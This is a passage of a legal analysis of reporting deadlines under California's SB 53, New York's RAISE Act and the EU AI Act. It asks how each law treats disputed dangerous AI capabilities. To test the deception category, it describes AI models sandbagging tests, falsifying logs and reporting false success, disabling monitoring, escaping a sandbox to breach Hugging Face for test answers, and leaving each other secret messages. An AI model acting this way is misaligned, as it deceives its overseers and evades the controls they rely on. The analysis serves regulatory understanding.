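# When reporting deadlines start under AI incident laws if a dangerous capability is disputed

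## What is a reporting clock, and which AI laws have one?

AI incident reporting laws require the companies that build the largest AI models to tell a public authority about serious incidents within a fixed number of hours or days. California, New York and the European Union have all enacted such laws. Depending on the law, the reporting clock starts when the company discovers an incident, becomes aware of it, or has grounds to believe that it happened. The wording matters most when a company and outsiders disagree about what a model can do.

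Suppose a university team testing an AI model emails its developer on a Monday to report that the model, released a month ago, gave the team working help with a difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. On Thursday the developer replies that its staff ran the same prompts and cannot reproduce the result. Nobody has been harmed. Has any reporting deadline started?

### The four parts of a clock

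A reporting clock consists of an event the company must report, the knowledge that starts the countdown (the trigger), a deadline, and a recipient. California's law requires a company to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, so the trigger is discovery.

Disputes are usually about the event that must be reported or the trigger that starts the deadline, and seldom about the deadline's length or the recipient. The event and the trigger are easy to confuse. The developer in the example could accept everything in the email and still dispute the event, because the law requires reports of incidents and a capability may not be one. Now suppose instead that people have died in an attack and the developer doubts that its model played any part. If the model did play a part, the event is clearly reportable, and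 the remaining dispute is about the trigger, which is when the developer knew enough for the deadline to start running. The university's email raises both disputes, so a developer has two separate ways to conclude that no deadline has started.

Some related reports are due on a regular schedule, regardless of what has happened or what the developer knows. Both state laws require the biggest developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. (Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.) If a developer's assessment covers a disputed result, a state office could learn of it from the summary before any incident clock starts.

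### The three laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since 1 January 2026. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every "frontier developer" must report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law defines four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm.

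Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, including the four categories of incident, follow California's almost word for word, but the reporting clock is different. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the act, gives a developer 72 hours to report, and that period can start in either of two ways, depending on what the developer knows.

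The European Union's AI Act is a much broader law, but only its duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models on the market) matter here. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The act requires these providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice translates that requirement into deadlines in days for the companies that sign it.

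| Law | In effect | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Every frontier developer | "Discovering" the critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Every frontier developer, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | A "determination" that an incident has occurred, or facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that it has | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
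| Both state laws, imminent danger | As above | As above | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |
| EU AI Act | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No state of knowledge named | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
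| EU Code of Practice | Alongside the act's duties | Signatories | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in the incident | 2 to 15 days, by kind of harm | As for the act |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, identifies legislation in three other states that closely resembles the California and New York laws. Illinois recently approved S.B. 315, and bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

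The university team can file its own report, because both state laws open their reporting channels to members of the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where anyone can report a critical safety incident confidentially. The filer must give the date of the incident, a short plain description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. A public report does not by itself start the developer's deadline, because the trigger in both states is what the developer discovers, determines or learns.

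### Which companies the laws cover

For much of 2026, it was hard to tell which developers SB 53 covered. The law has no register of developers, so outsiders have to judge from revenue and training compute, and companies often don't disclose their compute.

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably cross it soon. As of 26 January 2026, more than three weeks after the law took effect, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers. It named OpenAI as the only *large* one, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic and Google, the kind of companies the law was written for, were not named, but the law may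 still cover them, because a company that has crossed the threshold must report even if it has not announced that it crossed.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that the public list was too short. On 19 December 2025 it published a compliance framework for SB 53, and in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) it referred to "frontier AI developers like ourselves", but it gave no compute figure. Anthropic had endorsed the bill and might have published the framework voluntarily, so this is decent evidence but not proof. Even so, Anthropic would find it awkward to tell the state's Attorney General that it is not a frontier developer.

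On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company's practices line up with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its section on critical safety incidents covers detection, triage, investigation and external reporting. By July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

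A company's published safety framework does not show that a law applies to it. Companies had been publishing these frameworks voluntarily since 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one in December 2025, including Cohere, Naver and G42. A framework written to meet a particular statute is stronger evidence, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both produced one. Outside analysts have placed two companies, OpenAI and xAI, above the SB 53 threshold. Anthropic treats itself as covered. Google DeepMind and Meta are probably covered too, but this is an inference from how close the large laboratories were to the threshold a year earlier.

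In July 2026 the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) still advised businesses to run their own analysis of whether the law applies to them. In November Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, listed the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions that California makes at the start of implementation. Two official steps should help clarify which companies are covered. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. New York will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement, which will give at least one government office a list of them.

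In both states, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties under these laws (up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York). The revenue test for large developers uses the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can move from one group to the other each January. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York exempts universities and limits its act to models with some connection to the state, whereas SB 53 has no such territorial limit.

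The EU rules cover more models than the American ones. CSIS found that the EU's compute thresholds are lower and that the EU can also designate smaller models directly. A model large enough to fall under SB 53 will ordinarily fall under the EU rules too if its developer offers it in the EU.

### What it means to know what a model can do

A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone has asked it to. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to grave harm. A capability is disputed when outsiders say the model has it and the developer denies this or has not confirmed it.

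People find out about capabilities through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to get the model's best performance. One team may type a question into a chat window, while another may spend three weeks refining prompts, connect the model to specialist software and train it further on examples of the task. The two teams can honestly report opposite results for the same model. So a failed test can always mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the testers did not find out how to elicit it. A successful test is stronger evidence, though the testers may have misjudged the result.

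Actual knowledge is what a person or company knows. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. If the university's email sits unread in a shared inbox for three weeks, the developer has no actual knowledge of its contents, but a regulator applying a constructive standard could still count the deadline from the day somebody should have opened it.

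New York's two triggers depend on the terms "determination" and "reasonable belief." A determination is the company's own formal conclusion that a reportable event has occurred, so the company has considerable control over its timing. A reasonable belief is one that the known facts would justify in a reasonable person, whether or not the company has formed it. In a sizable company, it may also be unclear who has to know those facts. An engineer may get the university's prompts to work on Wednesday, and the lawyers may not hear about it until a month later. The Future of Life Institute found that company frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide, which leaves it uncertain whose conclusion counts as the company's.

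### Four disputes behind one reply

A developer that replies "We cannot reproduce your result" may have any of four disagreements in mind, and different evidence settles each.

The simplest disagreement is over whether the result reproduces. Models give varying answers to the same prompt, so a few attempts prove little. If a behaviour appears on average once in 200 tries, a developer that makes ten tries will miss it about 95% of the time. Differences in elicitation can push the two sides' results further apart. This disagreement mostly affects the trigger, because each successful repetition adds to the facts a reasonable person would draw a conclusion from. The remedy is more testing, with both sides sharing their exact prompts, settings and number of attempts.

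A developer may also get the same output but disagree about what it implies for risk, perhaps because the model's answer restates a textbook. Both state laws allow for this argument, since their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A study comparing what people can achieve with and without the model would help resolve this disagreement, while running the prompts again would not. Such a study can easily take longer than a 15-day deadline allows, let alone a 72-hour one.

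It may also be unclear which model produced the result. The team may have used another company's product built on the developer's model, an older version, or a copy whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) someone had since altered. In both states, the reporting duty covers incidents pertaining to the developer's own frontier models, and California only encourages reports about models below the compute threshold. A developer that has changed its model since the result can truthfully say that it no longer behaves this way, but that doesn't show how the model behaved before the change. If the developer hosts the model, its logs can often settle the matter, but the developer holds them. If people have downloaded the weights and run the model on their own machines, there may be no logs.

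Finally, the two sides may agree on all of this and still disagree about whether what happened meets the legal definition. The university team has found a capability. More testing can't settle whether a capability can ever be a "critical safety incident" in California or New York, or a "serious incident" in Europe, because that depends on the wording of the statutes.

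## Can a disputed capability be a reportable incident at all?

A disputed capability usually cannot be a reportable incident. The deadlines in California and New York cannot start until something has happened that fits the definition of a critical safety incident, even if the developer has read all of the outside researchers' findings and agrees with them.

The 24-hour rule for imminent danger has the same limit, because in both states it applies only when the danger comes from a critical safety incident. A developer that learns its model is helping somebody plan a murder has no 24-hour duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act unless such an incident has already occurred, though other laws may require it to act.

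### The four categories

SB 53 (as reproduced by AGORA) and the RAISE Act (2026 text from the New York State Legislature) define a critical safety incident in the same words. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports the same definition in Illinois's S.B. 315. An event must fit at least one of four categories to qualify.

| Category | What has to happen | Harm required |
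|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| Mass harm | A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm that results from it |
| Loss of control | Someone loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

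Stealing a model's weights is not a reportable incident until it leads to a bodily injury, however capable the model is. One injury is enough, and it need not be serious. The same rule applies to loss of control, a term that neither law defines.

Neither statute makes clear how much harm the mass-harm category requires. Arnold and Llerena take it to require harm on the scale that defines a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). This is the natural reading, because one person falling ill hardly means that a risk of mass death has materialised. But a regulator could argue that the category covers "harm" without specifying an amount, and that one poisoning is harm from the same danger. New York's statute excludes a fall in the value of a company's shares from property damage, so losses from a stock-market panic after a cyberattack would not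 count towards the $1 billion.

### A definition with a risk assessment inside it

Only the deception category can cover an event in which nobody is harmed, so a capability that has hurt no one must qualify through that category. The model must have actually used deceptive techniques against its developer, so research showing only that it could do so does not establish an incident.

The main difficulty is the condition about risk. Deception counts only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." If developers had to report deception whatever the risk, they could still argue with the regulator about how dangerous it was, but only after the report was in. Under this condition, a developer can settle that question alone, before anyone else has heard of the deception. If it judges the added risk to be small, then in its view there was no incident, and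 so no report that could be late or incomplete.

The wording leaves room for that judgement. The statutes refer to an increase in risk but don't specify a baseline, which might be the developer's previous model, its own last risk assessment, or what outsiders previously believed. If a developer's assessment already assumed that the model would sometimes deceive it, the developer could argue that a real case demonstrates no increase in risk. "Demonstrates" is also a demanding standard. An episode in the logs may suggest that a model is more dangerous than people thought, but a careful engineer could still deny that it demonstrates this. The definition of catastrophic risk also requires that the risk be foreseeable and material, and that the model contribute materially to the harm.

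Neither law makes the developer's opinion decisive. California's Attorney General could argue in court that an episode did demonstrate the increase in risk, even if the company had concluded otherwise. But the company decides first, and it usually holds the logs. Arnold and Llerena object that the report should come before that decision, because it may be impossible to tell whether an incident indicates greater risk, or even whether it involved deception, without the information a report is meant to provide.

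### Three claims tested against the list

Even if the developer concedes every point in the university's email about the pathogen, there is no critical safety incident. The developer would be accepting that the result reproduces, that the help goes well beyond any textbook, and that the model is the one it released last month. But nobody has stolen the weights or lost control of the model, nobody has been hurt, and the model answered the questions without deceiving anyone. The EU AI Act leads to the same result. It defines a "serious incident" as one that has led to certain listed kinds of harm, so a capability that has harmed no one falls outside the definition, regardless of who is right about the capability.

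The best argument for counting the university's result comes from the legislatures' stated reasons for the laws, but it is probably not good enough. California's findings describe incident reporting as a way for the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, which is hard to reconcile with excluding the result. New York's findings contain a similar passage. A statement of purpose can help a court choose between two possible readings of a definition, but no category here can be read to cover a model giving a harmful answer in a test.

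The developer has other duties that bear on the email. In both states, frontier developers must not say anything materially untrue or misleading about the catastrophic risk their models pose, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Publicly denying the capability could therefore break the law, even though staying silent about it would not start a reporting deadline. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for assessing whether its models have capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If the developer commits in its framework to investigating credible outside findings, ignoring the email could be a violation. Neither duty requires the developer to report to the state within a fixed number of days.

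The email could still reveal an incident if the model had hidden the capability from its developer. A model that deliberately underperformed on the developer's biology tests, which researchers call sandbagging, would arguably have used a deceptive technique to subvert the developer's monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations would probably not apply, because the developer ran those tests to elicit knowledge of biology, not deception. However, a gap between the university's result and the developer's is weak evidence of sandbagging, because better elicitation by the university would also explain it.

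Deception in a customer's deployment comes closer to the definition. Suppose a bank uses the model to write software, and the bank's engineers discover that it skipped a failing test, put a false entry in the log and told them everything had passed. The exclusion for evaluations doesn't apply, because this happened in ordinary use. But the model deceived the bank, and the category requires deceptive techniques against the *developer*, aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. The definition of catastrophic risk in the same statute covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user," which suggests that legislators left customers out of this category deliberately. The bank's case qualifies only if the false log entry also misled the developer, for instance because the developer's misuse monitoring relied on that log.

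If it did, whether there was an incident depends on the risk. The bank's engineers might say that a model willing to falsify records is more dangerous in every setting, including those where it could do enormous damage. The developer might reply that the model took a shortcut on a dull task and that nothing about it suggests a risk of 50 deaths. Both could be looking at the same log entry, but there was an incident only if the engineers are right.

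An actual injury does not guarantee a report either. Suppose a man follows the model's instructions to make a toxin and puts one person in hospital. He used an ordinary account, so nobody gained unauthorised access to the weights. The model did as he asked, so it is hard to say anyone lost control of it, and it did not deceive its developer. That leaves mass harm, which on the natural reading requires a far larger attack. On the looser reading the injury might count, but the developer could still dispute the capability by arguing that the model did not give "expert-level assistance", or that the man could have found the same instructions online.

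One victim would be enough to make the incident reportable if he had run the model from stolen weights and the injury resulted from the theft. It would also be enough if an AI agent had escaped its operator's control and injured a hospital patient by interfering with a machine. So when there are few victims, whether the incident is reportable depends on how the injury came about.

### Cal OES and the Hugging Face breach

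California had to apply the list to a real event in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. It had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through an internal service for fetching software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it five days later.

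Two committees of the California State Assembly held a joint hearing on 10 August (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the state had received any reports through its SB 53 portal. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but said, without giving a reason, that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53.

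It is unclear which threshold Snow meant. He attributed the point to Bauer-Kahan, who had said earlier that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, a remark about which companies the law covers. If Snow was repeating that remark, he was talking about OpenAI rather than the breach, and he was contradicting the lawyers who in January named OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. He more probably meant the breach, because a few minutes earlier he had told the committees that the summer's incidents came to light through voluntary disclosure rather than a reporting obligation.

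Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them: computing power, spending, injury or death to 50 people, or a billion dollars. Snow answered that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds. Neither of them mentioned deception. The hearing's briefing paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also omits deception and describes reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but does not explain why this incident was not reportable.

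OpenAI was more cautious than the state. Its witness, John Lindsay, told the same hearing that he could not say categorically how the law classified the breach until the company finished its investigation.

#### What the exclusion for evaluations covers

Several press accounts gave the simple explanation that the breach happened during an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

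But the statute's exclusion appears only in the deception category, so an injury caused by a model through loss of control during a test could still have to be reported. Within the deception category, it excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena also conclude that the exclusion arguably does not apply, because as far as they knew the test was not meant to involve an attack on a real company.

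OpenAI had asked the models to break through computer security with their filters off, so one could reasonably reply that the test was meant to elicit behaviour like breaking out of the sandbox, even though the models aimed it at the wrong target. But this reply treats hacking and deception as the same behaviour, which would mean that the models did deceive OpenAI. Anyone who uses it would find it hard to also make the better argument, that the models did not deceive OpenAI.

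Secondhand summaries have also made the category too broad. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a law firm briefing, describes the category as covering a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but omits the exclusion for evaluations and the requirement of increased risk. A developer relying on that briefing would report far too much, whereas the press accounts might lead it to dismiss anything that happened in a test.

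#### Was Cal OES right?

The best case for Cal OES does not depend on the exclusion. The breach injured nobody and its known costs were far below a billion dollars, so the three categories that require harm do not apply. Exploiting a software flaw is also closer to picking a lock than to deceiving someone. Arnold and Llerena noted in July that the models might just have used every available means to finish the task, and that public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach was so far removed from mass injury and because most improvements in AI models add to what could go wrong. Lindsay's testimony supports this view, since he attributed the breach to an unusual combination of conditions, including reduced safeguards and an unusually persistent model that OpenAI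 used only internally.

The case against Cal OES became much stronger in late August, when METR published its independent investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The developer relies on those logs to see what its models are doing, so faking them is a very clear example of deception against monitoring.

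Whether the episode meets the condition about risk is unsettled, but there is an argument that it does. The definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of conduct, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The models had just done both. The episode need only have demonstrated a greater risk of mass harm, not caused mass harm. The most capable model involved was unreleased, but this does little to weaken the argument because the definition covers risks from developing and using a model as well as from deploying it.

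Cal OES's view was defensible on the facts public on 10 August. After METR's findings, it depends almost entirely on the judgement that the breach did not demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, and Cal OES has not publicly explained that judgement. Its view may not be final, because Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office enforces the law's penalties, has announced an investigation into the breach.

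The case for reporting Anthropic's incidents from the same summer is weaker. The company's witness, Kyla Guru, told the hearing that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Claude did not break out of the test environment, so less of its behaviour could be called deception. She added that one of the models was not a frontier model, so the duty to report does not cover it.

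In August OpenAI called on lawmakers to amend SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This suggests OpenAI saw a gap in the law, though a company can ask for a clearer rule without conceding that the existing one doesn't apply.

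### The definition New York replaced

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition. Under the 2025 bill, as summarised in National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a "safety incident" was either a known case of critical harm (at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) or a listed event that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of such harm. The list covered:

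- a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

The Hugging Face breach would easily have fitted this list, because the models acted in ways nobody had requested and OpenAI's controls failed. Nobody would have had to decide whether the models had deceived anyone. Stolen weights could have been reportable before anyone was injured, and the man with the toxin might have counted as an unauthorised user.

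Even the university's email might have described a reportable incident. A capability alone was not on the list, but if the team had bypassed safeguards meant to block such answers, it could have argued that this was a critical failure of a technical control. This is a little perverse, because the same argument would not apply to a developer that had installed no safeguards.

The 2025 text still left room for arguments about risk, because every listed event had to provide evidence that critical harm had become more likely. But that standard was easier to meet than one requiring an event to demonstrate a *material* increase in risk. A developer can also usually tell that its weights are missing or that a control has failed before it has finished assessing the risk.

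The 2026 bill repealed that article and replaced it with California's four categories. It also extended the duty to report to every frontier developer whose models have the required connection to New York. The earlier version covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

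## When does California's clock start?

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but doesn't define "discover." The most natural reading is that a developer discovers an incident when it learns of facts that meet the legal definition, even if it hasn't yet decided that they do. If that is right, the clock starts for a developer that accepts the facts and disputes only whether they meet the definition, but not for one that sincerely doubts the facts.

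### Two clocks and two discoveries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two reporting deadlines in section 22757.13(c) of the Business and Professions Code. A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident." If it "discovers that" an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must also disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

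The 24-hour clock therefore starts with a separate discovery. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use them in an attack that injures one person, and the developer learns this on 1 March 2027. California's general rule for counting days leaves out the first day, so the report to Cal OES is due by 16 March. If the developer then learns on 10 March that the thieves are about to poison a reservoir, it has 24 hours to tell the police, and the Cal OES deadline is still 16 March.

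A developer that alerts law enforcement under the 24-hour rule would still have 15 days to report to Cal OES, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Staff read the law this way even though the 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which might suggest that the alert replaces the report. The statute counts the 15 days from the discovery of the incident, although the analysis, read alone, could mean 15 days from the alert.

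*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) states that developers must notify Cal OES "immediately" of an imminent risk. The enacted text allows 24 hours and requires disclosure to the authority appropriate to the incident. A developer that relied on the paper's summary might notify only Cal OES when the law required it to notify the police.

The 24-hour rule applies only if the incident may still cause harm. If an attack has killed 60 people and the attackers are in custody, the incident may pose no further risk, in which case the developer has the full 15 days to report it.

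### Can a developer discover a risk that it disputes?

A disputed capability alone cannot start either clock, because both require a critical safety incident. But once such an incident has occurred, whether the 24-hour clock starts can depend on the disputed capability.

In another version of the stolen-weights example, there is no news about the reservoir. Outside researchers tell the developer that the stolen model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and that the thieves have been asking it how. The developer's own tests suggest that the model can't give that guidance. The earlier injury has already made the theft reportable within 15 days. Whether the theft also poses an imminent risk depends partly on who is right about the capability.

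In ordinary English, people can't discover something they believe to be false. So a developer that has tested the model thoroughly and is convinced that the researchers are wrong has not discovered an imminent risk. But the statute refers to a *risk* of death, and a developer can recognise a risk while thinking that the harm probably won't happen. If its staff think there is a one-in-five chance that the researchers are right, and they know that the thieves are trying to kill people, they can hardly deny that there is a risk. The developer has to be confident enough to dismiss the danger, and a few failed attempts to reproduce the result would not justify that confidence.

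The committee's September analysis gives "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of an event that calls for an urgent warning. This suggests that staff expected developers to warn the police as soon as they detected the danger. But under the bill's definition, help with a weapon that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident unless one of the other categories applies. A court could use the example to choose an early starting point for the 24 hours, but not to add a fifth category of incident.

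### Three readings of "discovering"

The Act defines twelve terms but not "discover", which has at least three plausible meanings in the 15-day rule.

| Reading | The 15 days start when the developer... | If it sincerely doubts the facts | If it accepts the facts but denies that they meet the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | knows what happened | Not started | Running |
| Classification | knows that what happened meets the definition | Not started | Not started |
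| Diligence | would have known what happened if it had taken reasonable care | May be running | Running |

The grammar favours the facts reading. The 15-day clock starts when a developer discovers the incident, while the 24-hour clock starts when it discovers *that* something is true of the incident. A homeowner can discover a gas leak by smelling it, without knowing how the safety code defines a leak. If legislators had wanted the 15 days to wait for a legal conclusion, they could have written "discovering that an event is a critical safety incident", as they used the same construction in the statute's next paragraph.

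The main argument for the classification reading is that Cal OES's reporting mechanism must include "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident", and a developer can't honestly give reasons for a conclusion it has not reached. But those reasons are due with the report, up to 15 days after the discovery, so a developer can learn the facts on the first day and spend the next two weeks working out whether they qualify. If the clock started only after that work was finished, the developer would have 15 days only for filling in a short form.

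The option to amend a report also suggests that the clock starts early. A developer that discovers more about an incident after its initial report "may file an amended report", so legislators evidently expected some first reports to be incomplete. This is only moderate support, because the provision assumes that there was an incident, and the Act has no procedure for withdrawing a mistaken report.

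In one finding, the legislature calls timely reporting essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks", and courts must construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. The classification reading would defeat much of the purpose of timely reporting, because a developer could delay the report by prolonging its own legal review. But in another finding, the legislature asks for information that is both "timely and accurate", which is a reason to let developers check the facts before they report.

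The diligence reading would prevent the most delay. Under the facts reading, a developer that never examines its logs may never discover what is in them, so it benefits from not looking. But a diligence standard is hard to read into "discovering," because the Legislature wrote reasonableness standards into other parts of the Act and left them out of the reporting clock. The Act protects a whistleblower who has "reasonable cause to believe" that her employer has broken the law, and it excuses a false statement about risk if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

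The Act covers careless monitoring through a separate duty. A large developer must publish a framework that covers how it identifies critical safety incidents, and then follow it. If it promises to review certain logs every day and neglects them for a month, it has broken that duty whether or not the 15 days have started. Courts therefore have less reason to interpret "discovering" broadly. However, smaller frontier developers have no framework duty, and a large developer can promise little in its framework.

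#### When the facts include a judgement about risk

The facts reading works well for stolen weights and injuries, because a developer usually knows whether they happened. It works much less well for deception, which counts as an incident only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether it does is partly a fact about the model and partly a judgement about what the evidence shows.

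Suppose an engineer reads a log on Monday and sees that a model has disabled a monitoring tool and hidden the change. By Friday the developer's safety team has concluded in good faith that the incident does not demonstrate a material increase in risk. A year later a court disagrees. If knowing about the hidden change counts as discovery, the developer discovered the incident on Monday and its report is nearly a year late. If discovery also requires recognising the increased risk, the developer did not discover the incident until the court ruled. Under that reading, developers with more optimistic safety teams would have longer to report.

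A court could avoid both results by starting the clock when the developer knew the particular facts that demonstrated the risk. That would be Monday if the developer could tell from the log what the model could have done with the monitoring off, or June if that only became clear from the tests that month. This reading fits the wording reasonably well, but it would still penalise a developer that had all the evidence and reasonably misjudged it. The Act protects developers that make false or misleading statements reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't extend that protection to late reports.

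#### Whose discovery counts

The statute refers to a "frontier developer" discovering an incident but doesn't specify who inside the company has to know. Under California's general law of agency, a principal is treated as having notice of whatever its agent has notice of and ought, in good faith and with ordinary care, to pass on (Civil Code section 2332). The engineer who read the log on Monday ought to have told somebody, so Monday is probably the developer's discovery date too, even if the legal department didn't hear about it until Friday.

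SB 53 requires large developers to let employees who work on safety risks raise concerns anonymously through an internal channel, and to share those disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If only the officers' knowledge counted, the 15-day clock could start almost three months after an employee had reported the incident through that channel.

### How the wording developed

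The bill used the word "discovering" before most of these difficulties arose. The same committee's *SB 53* analysis of July 2025 describes a version that already gave developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Attorney General. In that version, unauthorised access to a model's weights was an incident even if nobody was hurt, and a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls was an incident regardless of catastrophic risk. To discover either, a developer mostly had to find out that it had happened.

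Committee amendments in July added the 24-hour duty for an "imminent threat." Amendments on 5 September redirected the 15-day reports to Cal OES and, according to the September analysis, limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The enacted deception category also requires increased risk, a condition the July version lacked. Legislators made an incident much harder to recognise but kept the same word for recognising one. Under the July version, a developer that knew its weights were gone would have had little left to classify, so the difference between the facts and classification readings would seldom have mattered.

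The September analysis is inconsistent about when the clock starts. Its synopsis gives developers 15 days "of the incident", but its bill summary and later comments count from discovery. Under the synopsis's wording, a developer that first learned of an incident on day 20 would already have missed the deadline. The enacted text says "discovering", so the synopsis is almost certainly loosely worded. A court may consult a committee analysis when a statute is ambiguous, but the statute is clear on this point.

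The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which senators had for their final vote, gives the periods as 15 days and 24 hours but doesn't give a starting point. None of these descriptions explains what a developer must know to have discovered something. The legislative history rules out counting from the incident but offers little help in choosing among the three readings.

### The discovery rule for lawsuits

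California courts have ruled for decades on when a person discovered something, mostly in disputes over whether someone sued too late. Under their "discovery rule", the time limit for many lawsuits starts when the injured person discovers the grounds for the claim, and suspicion can be enough to start it.

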